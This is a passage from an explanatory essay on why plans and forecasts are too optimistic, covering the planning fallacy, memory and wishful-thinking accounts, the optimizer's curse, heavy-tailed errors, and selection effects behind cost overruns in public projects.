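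Garrett and Sharot then ran their own study of 100 people with more balanced frequencies, using events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. People updated by about the same amount in both directions, so Burton's result did not replicate. But when Garrett and Sharot applied Burton's other methods to the same data, two showed a significant bias in the opposite direction to Burton's and one showed a bias in the same direction. Burton and colleagues had complained of this kind of disagreement between methods. A quarter of the neutral cases would also have changed category under the alternative classification, which is hard to reconcile with the 2017 claim that misclassification is rare.

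More recent work has not settled the dispute. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*, a 2025 computer model, treats the asymmetry as an established finding that a good model should reproduce. Research on depression is indirectly relevant. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* describes the view that depressed people have lost the optimistic bias that healthy people have. The journalist Eric Dolan (2026), in *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, reports a study that found real pessimism about good events in people with symptoms of depression. If that is right, the difference between depressed and healthy people is weaker evidence that healthy people are too optimistic.

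The asymmetry for bad events has held up better than Shah and colleagues claimed, but its size is uncertain, and each side rejects the other's methods. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* suggested that the two sides design a study together. That would probably settle more than further replications by either side.

People may also stay optimistic without favouring good news. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* reports widespread conservatism, meaning that people change their beliefs less than they would under Bayes' theorem. A planner who starts too hopeful and learns slowly from every outcome, good or bad, will remain too hopeful for a long time.

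### Why planning is a separate question

The planning studies avoid the main problems with both methods because they compare each person's forecast with the date that person finished. Nobody has to estimate an average person's chances or fit an answer on a short scale. A few very long overruns can't explain why about 70% of the thesis students missed their own best guess, although they can make the average job late.

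Buehler and colleagues distinguish the planning fallacy from Weinstein's bias because people who commit the planning fallacy also know that similar jobs usually run late. In their classroom survey, students reported finishing 68% of their previous projects later than expected. General optimism could still contribute to the planning fallacy, since a person can be realistic about the past and too hopeful about the future in general. But it would not explain why a student who remembers finishing late two times out of three doesn't allow for such delays in her next forecast.

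## What makes a forecast from one's own plan too favourable?

A student who knows that she usually finishes late might still leave delays out of her next forecast for several reasons. She may be thinking only about the steps of the new plan. She may remember being late but be wrong about how long the work took. She may believe in an early date because she wants it to be true, or name one because it sounds good. Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker (2008), in *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, suggest that she may also be better off believing it, because it is pleasant to expect little work. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they differ on where the error lies. If she is only trying to sound good, her own judgement of when she will finish may be correct.

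### Planning without problems

In their third study, Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to say every thought aloud while they filled in a questionnaire, each alone with a tape recorder. Each student described a school project that they planned to finish in the next two weeks and predicted when it would be done. In the 67 audible recordings, an average of 71% of a student's thoughts were plans for the project, such as starting on Tuesday and finishing the rest on Wednesday. Only 3% were about what might get in the way. Another 7% were about past projects, mostly ones that had gone well. The students were 83.5% certain of finishing on time, but only 43.6% of them did.

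This is what we would expect if people took the inside view, but what they say aloud is an incomplete record of what shapes their forecasts. The students' predictions followed their deadlines very closely (a correlation of .87), yet only 15% of their thoughts mentioned a deadline. Memories of past delays could also have influenced the predictions without being mentioned. Buehler and colleagues found no link between what students thought about and how accurate they were. Students who finished on time had given 12% of their thoughts to past projects and the others 5%, a difference that could easily be chance. But with so few thoughts about the past to analyse, the study was unlikely to detect a link.

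Step-by-step planning can also make a forecast too favourable because small risks add up. Suppose an essay has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of finishing on time. If the delays are independent, the chance that all ten steps finish on time is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A student who checks the steps one by one will find each fairly safe, and may well feel the same about the whole essay. According to *Regulatory Focus and the probability estimates*, earlier research had shown that people generally overestimate the chance that several events will all happen.

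The 35% figure assumes that delays to different steps are independent. If the same bout of flu would delay every step, delays occur together, and the chance that every step finishes on time rises towards 90%. A real plan may also contain slack, so that one late step doesn't make the whole project late.

Suppose each step that goes wrong adds five days. On average, one of the ten steps goes wrong, so the essay takes an average of 25 days, against 20 if nothing goes wrong. Yet the most likely single course of events is still that every step goes to plan, which has a 35% chance. The chance that only the library book is late is just under 4%, as is the chance of a delay at any other single step alone. The average is longer than the most likely course because, as with the plumber's jobs, a step can run over by more than it can finish early.

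A planner who describes the smooth course has therefore picked the most likely story. Her mistake is to assume that it will probably happen. The certainty ratings suggest that people do make this mistake. If students had understood that their dates assumed nothing would go wrong, they could have said they were 35% certain of meeting them. Instead, students in the second and third studies reported high certainty about dates that most of them missed.

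If planners are too optimistic because delays don't occur to them, asking them to imagine delays should help. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) tried this in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*. In their first experiment, 78 students described how they would complete an assignment due within three weeks, some writing a best case, some a worst case and some a realistic account. They then said when they would finish if events went as described, and when they thought they would really finish.

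The realistic accounts read much like the best cases. They mentioned an average of half a problem each, compared with nearly six in the worst cases. Students who wrote a worst case said that if it came true, they would finish 0.7 days after the deadline. But they predicted that they would really finish 1.4 days before it, about the same as students who had imagined no difficulties. Everyone finished around the deadline, and a fifth of the students missed it, though none had expected to.

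Ignoring a worst case is often sensible, and outside raters also found these worst cases less plausible than the other accounts. Newby-Clark and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which students wrote one account of how they would finish, then another in case the first did not come true, then a third in case neither did. The instructions did not ask for pessimistic accounts, but the later ones contained more problems. The students predicted that they would finish 1.8 days before the deadline, close to their first accounts. They actually finished 1.0 days before it, almost exactly the average implied by their third accounts (0.9 days), which they had rated 3 out of 10 for plausibility.

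The ten-step essay shows how both judgements can be reasonable. Any particular story about a delay is unlikely, so a planner who considers such stories one at a time will be right to reject each. But it is more likely that at least one of them will happen than that nothing will go wrong. These students could easily produce pessimistic scenarios, but they went wrong in evaluating them. They seem to have asked whether each particular problem would happen, instead of how likely it was that at least one would. Someone who evaluates plans this way will overrate most plans with many steps, and the error grows with the number of steps. With twenty steps instead of ten, the chance that every step goes to plan is only 12%.

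### Explaining away the last delay

People can also treat each of their past delays as a separate case. After making their forecasts, the students with the tape recorders recalled a project of their own that had finished later than they expected, and a similar project of a friend's, and explained both. Four research assistants rated the reasons the students gave for their own lateness as more temporary, and more specific to that one project, than the reasons they gave for their friend's. The students also tended to blame outside circumstances more for their own lateness, although the evidence for this was weaker. All the differences were less than a point on a seven-point scale.

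Buehler and colleagues give the example of an academic who takes home a briefcase full of work for the weekend. He blames a visit from his in-laws for what he didn't finish last weekend. They are away this weekend, so he expects to get everything done. He may be right about the in-laws, but this time a leaking tap will interrupt him, and the weekend after that a friend will be passing through town. Although each cause is temporary, he can expect some kind of interruption every weekend.

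The evidence that people reason like this is weak. The students chose which failures to describe, and may have picked ones that really were exceptional. In the tutorial study, everybody explained the same assignment, and those who finished late also gave reasons that were more temporary and specific than those given by people who finished on time. But people with settled lives may finish on time more often, in which case both groups were describing their circumstances correctly. In both studies, people gave their explanations after making their forecasts, so neither study shows that excuses made anyone's forecast more optimistic.

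### Misremembering how long things took

The academic knows how his previous weekends went, but in a 2005 review, Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie argued that people often lack this knowledge. On their account, people remember past tasks as shorter than they were, so an evaluator who reasons well from those memories will still produce a forecast that is too short.

Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, reported two experiments that support this. People misjudged past and future durations in similar ways. Experience with the task affected both kinds of estimate in the same direction, as did a delay before estimating. People who were new to the task, and so had no memory of it to mislead them, did not underestimate how long it would take.

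The 2005 review, in a passage that Brunnermeier and colleagues reprint, describes a case in which experience made forecasts shorter. Pianists estimated how long they would take to play a piece that lasted about three minutes. They overestimated by 48% after about four hours of practice and by 11% after about fifteen hours, then underestimated by 19% after about thirty-five. Their estimates were most accurate after about fifteen hours, although one might expect the most practised pianists to be the most accurate if people simply learned from experience.

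The most direct test was to correct people's memories. *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008) reports three experiments. In two of them, students learned how long they had spent on a similar task before predicting how long they would take to count paper in one experiment and write an essay in the other. In the third, people in places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades learned how long a task had taken others on average before making their predictions. The information made predictions more accurate in all three experiments. This doesn't prove that false memories caused the original errors, because a correct figure would also help someone whose forecast was wrong because she had only been thinking about her plan.

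Unlike the other accounts, Roy and Christenfeld's does not involve optimism. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (2008), they tested tasks lasting between one and fifteen minutes. People overestimated the duration of tasks under two minutes and underestimated that of longer ones, both when remembering and when predicting. An evaluator that relied on such memories would overestimate the time needed for a plan made up of very short tasks.

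Griffin and Buehler, who co-wrote the 1994 studies, published a reply in the same year as the review. The 1994 results already posed a serious problem for the memory account. If students in the tutorial study had based their forecasts on their memory of earlier assignments, they would have predicted finishing about a day before the deadline. They predicted finishing about four days before it, and those who remembered finishing closest to the deadline did not make reliably later forecasts than the rest. Their memories were less favourable than their forecasts, so memory can't have been the source of the optimism.

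Misremembering also makes it hard to explain why people underestimate unfamiliar tasks. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe an experiment by Byram (1997) in which people expected to take 48 minutes on average to build a computer stand and took 76. Few of them can have had much experience of this, so if people only underestimate tasks that they misremember, their estimates should have been about right.

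The two sides mostly studied different things. The memory experiments concern minutes of work, while the tutorial students were remembering dates. A student could correctly remember that her last essay was late but wrongly remember that it took ten hours instead of fifteen. She would then find it easier to blame the delay on something other than the amount of work, such as a busy week. None of these studies tested that combination, but if it occurs, faulty memory could explain part of the error in hours, and the other explanations would account for the error in dates.

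### Wanting to finish early

If wishes affect forecasts, giving people a reason to want an early finish should make their forecasts earlier. Byram tested this by having people look at origami instructions, predict how long the folding would take them, and then do it. Half of them, chosen at random, would earn $4 if they were as fast as the quickest quarter of a comparison group, $2 if they were in the faster half and $1 if they beat the slowest quarter. The others received $3 regardless of their speed.

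| | Average prediction | Average time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Paid a fixed sum | 10.1 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
| Paid for speed | 6.7 minutes | 9.8 minutes |

The reward changed what people expected but not how fast they folded. People who were paid a fixed sum were not optimistic on average, so the whole bias in this experiment seems to come from the reward.

People who stand to earn more for speed may forecast shorter times because of wishful thinking, or because they plan to try harder and reasonably expect that to help. In the second case, their mistake is about the task, because they overestimate how much effort speeds up folding paper. We could distinguish the two explanations if the reward depended on something people couldn't influence, but a forecast of one's own work always leaves some room for effort.

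Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. People who expected a tax refund typically predicted that they would send in their forms about 28 days before the deadline, but sent them about 15 days before it. Those who expected no refund predicted 17 days and managed 13. The refund group therefore expected to file about 11 days earlier than the other group, but filed only about 2 days earlier. Refunds were not assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

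Newby-Clark and colleagues also used tax returns to find out why people ignore pessimistic scenarios. They asked 98 students to write a story in which they posted their return either four weeks early or on deadline day, and told half of each group to make the story plausible and the other half to make it implausible. The students then predicted when they would really post their return. Another 98 students then each read one story and the instructions its writer had received, and predicted when the writer would post the return.

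| Story | Writer's prediction | Reader's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Early, plausible | 19.5 days before deadline | 24.3 days before deadline |
| Early, implausible | 11.9 days | 18.8 days |
| Last day, plausible | 14.0 days | 3.5 days |
| Last day, implausible | 15.8 days | 9.3 days |

Writers predicted earlier finish dates when a story about finishing early was plausible than when it was implausible. When the story was about a last-minute finish, plausibility made no difference to their predictions. Readers took both kinds of story seriously. Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that writers were motivated to dismiss bad news about their own plans. That would be a worse fault in an evaluator than judging scenarios one at a time, because it would mean applying a stricter standard to unwelcome evidence.

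The result is weaker than it looks, because the difference that plausibility made to the writers only just reached statistical significance. It also seems fairly sensible for writers to have ignored an invented story, since they knew their own habits and knew that the experimenter had dictated the date, whereas readers had little else to go on. Among the pairs whose real posting dates Newby-Clark and colleagues could obtain, readers of early stories predicted a date 9.5 days too early on average, and readers of last-day stories one about a week too late. The writers' own predictions were only about three days too early.

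Newby-Clark and colleagues suggest that people may also ignore setbacks because they believe they can get round them. They might assume, for example, that if their computer breaks they can borrow a friend's. In earlier studies, imagining an unwelcome outcome did change people's forecasts of an election result or the success of a job search, over which they had less control. A planner who expects to get round a setback has considered it and judged that it won't delay her. She is overrating her ability to cope, and her wishes may encourage this mistake but need not cause it.

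An evaluator swayed by wishes would make its largest errors about the plans that promise most. But the people in these experiments had only one job, which they hoped would go quickly. The reward distorted their forecast of that job but did not lead them to look for a job that they would misjudge.

### Forecasts for an audience

People gave all of these forecasts to a researcher, and they may have been optimistic partly to make a good impression. Pezzo, Pezzo and Stone argued for this explanation in 2006 and reported that people were less optimistic when their forecasts were anonymous. The second study by Buehler and colleagues is evidence against it, since students were just as optimistic when they knew that the researchers would check the accuracy of their forecasts.

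The two findings are compatible because knowing that someone will check a forecast is different from having no audience. Everyone in the 1994 study gave a forecast to an experimenter, whatever they knew about its purpose. A student who wanted to seem hard-working and believed her own forecast might also have seen no conflict between impressing the researcher and being accurate. The 1994 result is evidence against deliberate exaggeration by people who privately expected to be late, but it doesn't show what the same students would have predicted anonymously.

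An overly favourable date shows a fault in the planner's judgement only if the planner believes it. A builder who tells a client "six weeks" while privately expecting ten has judged the job soundly but is misleading the client. If he then orders materials and books his next job on the basis of six weeks, he has persuaded himself as well. The forecast alone can't distinguish these cases, but decisions that depend on it could.

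### A model in which optimism pays

The explanations so far treat optimism as a defect. The economist Brunnermeier and colleagues ask what a person would believe if her beliefs were set to make her as well off as possible. They assume that people enjoy or dread the future in advance. Someone who expects little work tomorrow feels better today, but because of that belief she also does too little today, which leaves her with an unpleasant amount tomorrow.

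Suppose a student has an essay to write over a weekend. On Saturday she learns that the first half needs six hours of work, and on average the second half will need six as well. She can work on either day but must finish on Sunday. In the model, the unpleasantness of *w* hours of work in a day is *w*²/2, so a long day is disproportionately bad and spreading the work evenly is least unpleasant. She therefore does half of what she believes to be the total on Saturday, and she does whatever remains on Sunday.

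In the model, her well-being is the average of how she feels on the two days. How she feels on Saturday depends on that day's work and the work she expects on Sunday. How she feels on Sunday depends on that day's work and on Saturday's, weighted by δ. If δ is 0, Saturday's work no longer affects her on Sunday, and if δ is 1, it counts as much as Sunday's.

When δ is 0, her well-being is highest if she believes the second half of the essay will take two hours. The table compares her with a realist, ignoring random variation in the workload.

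| | Believes second half needs | Works Saturday | Works Sunday | Saturday feeling | Sunday feeling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours | −36 | −18 | −27 |
| Optimist | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | −16 | −32 | −24 |

The optimist has a worse Sunday, and the unpleasantness of her actual work rises from 36 to 40. She is still better off overall because her Saturday was so much better, partly due to a false belief about Sunday. In general, the best belief about the second half is (1 − δ)/(3 + δ) times the first half. This fraction falls from a third to zero as δ rises from 0 to 1, because she can still take comfort on Sunday in having had an easy Saturday. The model also implies overconfidence, since uncertainty about how much work remains is unpleasant and she is best off feeling certain.

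The most distinctive prediction is about deadlines. Before the weekend, the student is more realistic than she will be on Saturday. She can see that she will do too little that day, so she sets herself a deadline for part of the essay. Once the deadline determines how much she does on Saturday, optimism about Sunday no longer does her any harm, and in the model she then believes that Sunday will be free. Unless δ is 0, this deadline is looser than the one that would spread her work most evenly, so a teacher who wanted to improve the work would set a stricter one.

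Brunnermeier and colleagues compare their model with an experiment by Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), who paid people to proofread three texts within three weeks. Some had evenly spaced deadlines, some chose their own and some had only the final one. People who could choose set themselves deadlines before the final one, but didn't space them evenly. They performed better than people with only the final deadline and worse than those with evenly spaced ones, as the model predicts.

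The model fits these results well, but someone who simply knows that she puts things off would also set deadlines, and might set them too loosely. The model's distinctive claim is that the same person is realistic about the work beforehand and becomes too optimistic once she has started. Testing that claim would require forecasts from the same people before and during the work, which deadlines and proofreading scores don't provide.

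The model also predicts that rewarding speed will make forecasts more optimistic and rewarding accuracy will make them less so. Byram's origami experiment and the tax returns agree with the prediction about speed. For the one about accuracy, Brunnermeier and colleagues cite the second study by Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald, in which 60 students solved word puzzles after some practice. Students with no reward for accuracy expected to take 4.1 minutes and took 5.4. Those who could earn $2 for a forecast within a minute of their actual time, or $4 for one within thirty seconds, expected to take 5.8 minutes and took 5.5.

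The 2005 review by Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie gives different figures from the same study, with students paid for speed underestimating by 9% and the rest overestimating by 5%. The two sets of figures are consistent if both groups that Brunnermeier and colleagues describe were also paid for speed, because their combined forecasts were about 9% too low. In that case, paying a few dollars for accuracy removed the optimism that paying for speed had created. This supports the model, but it would also follow from other accounts. Someone who had been giving a hopeful figure to impress the researcher might stop once it cost her money, and someone who hadn't thought hard about the question might think harder if she were paid for accuracy.

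The model also has an explanation for the lack of bias in many laboratory tasks. If people have to stay for the full hour anyway, they gain nothing from believing the task will be short. People could leave as soon as they had built Byram's computer stand, and they badly underestimated how long it would take. His fixed-pay origami group didn't underestimate, though folding paper for ten minutes may not be unpleasant enough to give people a reason to deceive themselves.

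All of these experiments are older than the model, so the results it had to match were already known. None of the evidence the paper cites measures the theory's central benefit, that optimists have a better Saturday. The harm, which comes from spreading work badly over time, is also hard to find in the shorter experiments, because a ten-minute task leaves little work to spread.

This is nevertheless the account that comes closest to describing a person who chooses her own error. In the model, a belief is optimal if no other belief would give the person greater well-being. The economists work out which belief that is, and the model contains no step at which the student compares beliefs and adopts one. To make that comparison, she would need to know that the second half of the essay takes about six hours, because otherwise she could not weigh a pleasant Saturday against a long Sunday. She would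 then have to believe that it takes two hours while some part of her kept the correct figure.

The same belief can arise more simply. A person who felt better on Saturdays when she was hopeful, and never suffered badly for it on Sundays, could become habitually hopeful without having an accurate estimate for this particular essay, even a hidden one. Her forecasts would look the same either way, so a researcher looking for a hidden estimate would have to catch people acting on it, for example by quietly keeping Sunday free while insisting that they won't need it.

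People sometimes favour optimism on purpose. *Optimistic About Optimism* proposes that they recommend it because they believe it improves performance and so makes success more likely. This is nearly the reverse of the model, in which optimism makes the work go worse but the day beforehand more pleasant. Someone who talks herself into an early date because she thinks it will spur her on does not regard the date as an error, since she expects her optimism to make it come true.

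Even if a student did choose her belief for comfort, she would not be exploiting her evaluator. Brunnermeier and colleagues assume that people plan sincerely with whatever beliefs they have, so once she believes Sunday's work will be short, she makes the best plan she can on that basis. She has lowered her evaluator's estimate of the work, but she is not searching for a plan that the evaluator will overrate.

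## Can choosing the best-looking plan explain the overrating by itself?

Forgotten delays, faulty memories and wishful thinking all make a planner rate a plan too highly. But a planner with none of these faults will still be disappointed on average if she compares several plans and picks the one she rates highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed it can be large. Harrison and March had made the same basic point in 1984, and Smith and Winkler borrowed their term "postdecision surprise" for the gap between what a decision maker expects and what she gets. If the effect of choosing is large enough, it may explain why plans fall short without any separate bias.

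### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose someone is comparing three plans that are all worth 0 points. Her ratings are right on average, but they have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. She chooses the plan with the highest rating. That rating will be below 0 only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. On average it is 0.85, so she expects 0.85 points more than she gets.

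| Plans compared | Average disappointment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

The disappointment grows with the number of plans, but more and more slowly. With 30 plans it is about twice the standard deviation of the estimates, according to a textbook passage that lukeprog quotes in the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that does not depend on the bell curve. As before, E is a plan's rating and V is its worth. Compare the plan she chooses with the plan that is really best, which may be the same one:

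E(chosen) − V(chosen) ≥ E(chosen) − V(best) ≥ E(best) − V(best)

The left-hand inequality holds because the chosen plan can't be worth more than the best one, and the right-hand one holds because she chose the plan with the highest rating. Since her ratings are unbiased, E(best) − V(best) averages zero, so the upward error of the chosen plan must average zero or more.

The average disappointment is greatest when the plans are equal in worth. When they differ, the best plan often gets the highest rating because it is better, and a lucky error is less likely to be the reason. If the three plans are worth −1, 0 and 1, she picks the best one 73% of the time and her average disappointment falls to 0.54. If they are worth −2, 0 and 2, she picks the best one 92% of the time and the disappointment is 0.21. The 2006 article gave much smaller figures of 0.22 and 0.05. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction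 to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced these to an error in their simulation, so differences between plans reduce disappointment less than they had first reported.

The effect also depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose two plans have equal worth, and a planner is equally likely to rate each one a point too high or a point too low. She chooses the plan with the higher rating, or either one if they tie. If the errors are independent, at least one plan is rated too high 75% of the time, and she overrates her chosen plan by half a point on average. If she always makes the same error on both plans, she overrates her choice half the time and underrates it the other half, so her average error is zero.

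The optimizer's curse is strongest when an evaluator makes different mistakes about different plans, but people probably make many of the same mistakes across their own plans. A builder who has forgotten about a strike, for example, will leave it out of every schedule he draws up, so the omission can't make one schedule look better than another.

### Correcting for the choice

In most real decisions, the plans differ in worth and the planner also makes errors. Suppose the plans' worth has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 1. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best-rated of ten plans will have an average rating of 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18. Half of the variation in ratings comes from real differences and half from error, so on average the winner is worth only half its rating, or about 1.09.

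The chosen plan turns out to be worth 1.09 less than the planner expected, but a plan picked at random would have been worth 0. In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) says of the name that the optimizer expects too much from its decisions, but the decisions themselves aren't bad.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each rating with a prior, which here means a belief about how much such plans are worth in general. If *m* is the average worth of such plans, *s* the standard deviation of their worth and *e* the standard deviation of the errors, the corrected rating is

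*m* + [*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)] × (rating − *m*)

When *s* and *e* are equal, the fraction is a half, and a rating of 2.18 shrinks to 1.09. When *e* is twice *s*, the fraction is a fifth, and the same rating shrinks to 0.44. A planner who uses the corrected ratings will not be disappointed on average if her prior is right. Smith and Winkler call this kind of correction "disciplined skepticism".

If a planner is equally unreliable about every plan, the correction shrinks all her ratings by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged, so she chooses the same plan but expects a worse result. The correction can change her choice when she knows some plans better than others.

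A commenter on lukeprog's post invented a good example of this. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each is marked with an estimate of how many. One estimate, 50, is exact. The commenter made the other nine noisy by adding the difference between the rolls of two twenty-sided dice to the true number of coins, which gave 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box marked 60 looks best, but all nine boxes with noisy estimates contain 45 coins, so the box marked 50 is the right choice.

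Ben-Haim asks where a planner is supposed to get the prior, and several commenters on the post had the same worry. In the coin example, she can get it from the estimates. The standard deviation is about 8.2 for the difference between two twenty-sided dice and about 8.5 for the nine noisy estimates. The dice account for nearly all the variation, so the nine boxes probably contain almost the same number of coins. She should therefore move the estimate of 60 almost all the way back to the average of the nine, which is 48.6. That lowers it to about 49, so the box marked 50 now looks better.

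This works because she has nine boxes and knows how noisy the estimates are. Someone choosing between three ways to extend her house has neither advantage, so she would have to learn from other people's extensions how far such plans usually fall short. If her prior is too hopeful, her corrected ratings will be too hopeful as well.

### When each person has a different prior

People often disagree about what makes a plan good, and this is enough to make them look overoptimistic to each other. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, studied people who reason correctly from different prior beliefs. When they pick the action they think most likely to succeed, they are more likely to pick one whose chances they overestimate than one they underestimate.

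Suppose Ann and Ben each want to open a café. Ann thinks a café would have a 70% chance of success by the harbour and a 50% chance by the station. Ben thinks the reverse. So Ann opens by the harbour and Ben by the station, and each thinks the other is too optimistic by 20 percentage points. If the true chance is 60% in both places, each has overrated their own café by ten points and underrated the other's by ten.

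The American business owners whom Cooper and colleagues surveyed also rated their own chances well above those of similar businesses. Van den Steen's model can explain this gap without assuming that people want to feel good about themselves. It less easily explains why some owners considered their success certain, since disagreement about where to open a café or what to sell would rarely justify certainty.

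Van den Steen also shows that such people tend to credit their successes to their own choices and blame their failures on outside causes. If Ann's café fails, she has reason to suspect something other than the location, because she still believes the location was good. The students in the 1994 studies explained their late projects in a similar way. Ann can reach her explanation without wishing to protect her self-image, which is the motive psychologists usually give for such explanations.

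Smith and Winkler's correction doesn't help Ann, because her 70% estimate already takes her prior into account. Given that prior, she should expect no disappointment. To correct her error, she would have to treat Ben's disagreement as evidence that her prior is wrong. "Rational" in Van den Steen's title therefore means only that people reason consistently from what they already believe, which may be inaccurate.

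### When searching harder stops helping

When errors follow a bell curve, comparing more plans always raises the average worth of the one chosen. If the planner whose errors vary as much as her plans do rates 10,000 plans instead of ten, the winner's average rating rises from 2.18 to about 5.4, and its average worth from 1.09 to about 2.7. The gap between rating and worth widens, so she is more disappointed on average, but she also ends up with a better plan on average.

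But suppose she also makes a serious blunder, such as misplacing a decimal point, when rating one plan in a thousand. Each blunder adds between 50 and 150 points to a plan's rating, and blunders are equally common for good and bad plans.

| Plans compared | Chance of at least one blunder | Average worth of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.1 |

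A planner does better comparing a hundred plans than ten, but if she compares 10,000, she does hardly better than if she had picked one at random. She will have made about ten blunders in rating them, and the plan with the largest blunder nearly always gets the highest rating. Searching widely and taking the highest rating leads her to these blunders even though she isn't looking for them.

Blunders in this example can't exceed 150 points. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers errors with no such limit. In its model, someone accepts any option rated above a bar, then keeps raising the bar. Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. The paper proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and extreme values of true worth become rare sufficiently faster, the average worth of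 the accepted options falls back to that of all options as the bar rises. An option that clears a very high bar has almost certainly done so because of an enormous error, so its rating is no longer a guide to its worth.

Kwa and colleagues also proved the opposite result for errors whose tails shrink faster than any exponential, such as a bell curve's. In that case, if worth has no upper limit, the average worth of the accepted options grows without limit as the bar rises. Both proofs assume that an error's size is unrelated to the option's worth, which Kwa and colleagues concede seems to be false in practice. If errors are larger for bad plans than for good ones, searching harder could leave the planner with a worse plan than average.

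They studied language models trained to earn high scores from a learned model of human preferences. The scores from the two scoring models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too, though they warn that later systems may differ. A person comparing three holidays is unlikely to encounter a one-in-a-thousand error, so these results matter less to her than they would if somebody else had already searched widely and shown her only the best-looking option.

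A planner who knows she sometimes blunders can protect herself by treating very high ratings as a warning. In the example, a plan rated 5 is probably a good plan whose rating contains an ordinary error, and she should expect it to be worth about 2.5. A rating of 90 is almost certainly the result of a blunder, and she should expect that plan to be worth about 0. She does best by choosing the plan rated 5.

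### Cost overruns: error, selection or deceit?

Large public projects are a good place to look for the optimizer's curse because governments turn down many proposals for each railway or bridge they build, and because these projects have the best records of estimated and actual costs. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) covered 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total. It compared each project's final construction cost, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate decision makers had when they approved the project. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects and were 28% higher on average. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

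Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that the best explanation was lying. They argued that if forecasters were making honest technical mistakes, their estimates would be too high about as often as too low. They also found no improvement in accuracy over 70 years, despite decades of work on data and methods. They accepted that excessive optimism could produce the same figures, but found it hard to believe that a whole profession would fail to learn for so long. Promoters have good reason to understate costs, because a project that looks cheap is more likely to get funding.

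The most direct evidence they cite comes from Wachs, who interviewed planners, consultants and officials involved in American public transport. Many told him they had to "cook" their forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started. One planner admitted repeatedly lowering the cost figures and raising the passenger figures for a project to please a local politician. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial, and it concerned only a small number of projects.

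Promoters can also mislead without inventing figures. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe "salami tactics", introducing costs and risks one slice at a time. Leaving out safety measures at first makes a project more likely to win approval, and the government will have to pay for them later anyway. A promoter who does this on purpose is exploiting the ministry's judgement rather than his own.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues state flatly in their abstract that error cannot explain the overruns, but in the article they write that they have not provided final proof of lying. Their argument about learning is also weaker than it looks, because the students who remembered finishing most of their projects late did not learn from this either, and nobody was paying them to be optimistic. Flyvbjerg and colleagues gave honest delusion a larger role in their 2009 article on infrastructure.

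Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, found a more basic problem, which is that honest errors should be too high about as often as too low only across all proposed projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues could observe only the projects that governments had built, and governments tend to build the ones that look cheap or beneficial. Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that if forecasts are right on average across all proposals, and a better forecast makes approval more likely, then the approved projects will do worse than forecast on average. This holds even if politicians also have other reasons for their choices.

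Suppose a government has three possible projects that would all cost the same, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. If it builds the one with the lowest estimate, that project will run over unless all three estimates were too high, which happens one time in eight. The government will therefore see overruns in 87.5% of the projects it builds, close to the 86% that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found, even though its forecasters are honest and unbiased. Real projects differ in cost, so a real government would need stiffer competition between projects to see overruns this often.

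Selection can also explain why estimates did not improve. If forecasters are right on average across all proposals, they have no bias to correct. More precise methods should still reduce the overruns, because when errors are smaller, the chosen proposals are overrated by less.

Eliasson and Fosgerau estimated the size of the effect using 461 road and rail investments that competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010 to 2021. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% led to cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of about 15%, and a standard deviation of 50% raised both to about 30%. When they selected only a tenth of a larger pool, with a standard deviation of 40%, costs ran over by almost 40%. A survey of 21 earlier studies had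 found average overruns between 0% and 50%, so selection could produce overruns of a realistic size.

The simulation shows only that selection could explain the overrating by itself. Eliasson and Fosgerau had no outcomes for the rejected projects, so they had to assume how large the errors were. They also assumed that officials choose strictly by the ratio of benefits to costs, although some of the studies they cite found that this ratio had little or no influence on what governments built. They reply that cost alone nearly always matters, because money is scarce, and that people use informal guesses about costs and benefits to rule out many ideas before anyone publishes a forecast. They say that they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion.

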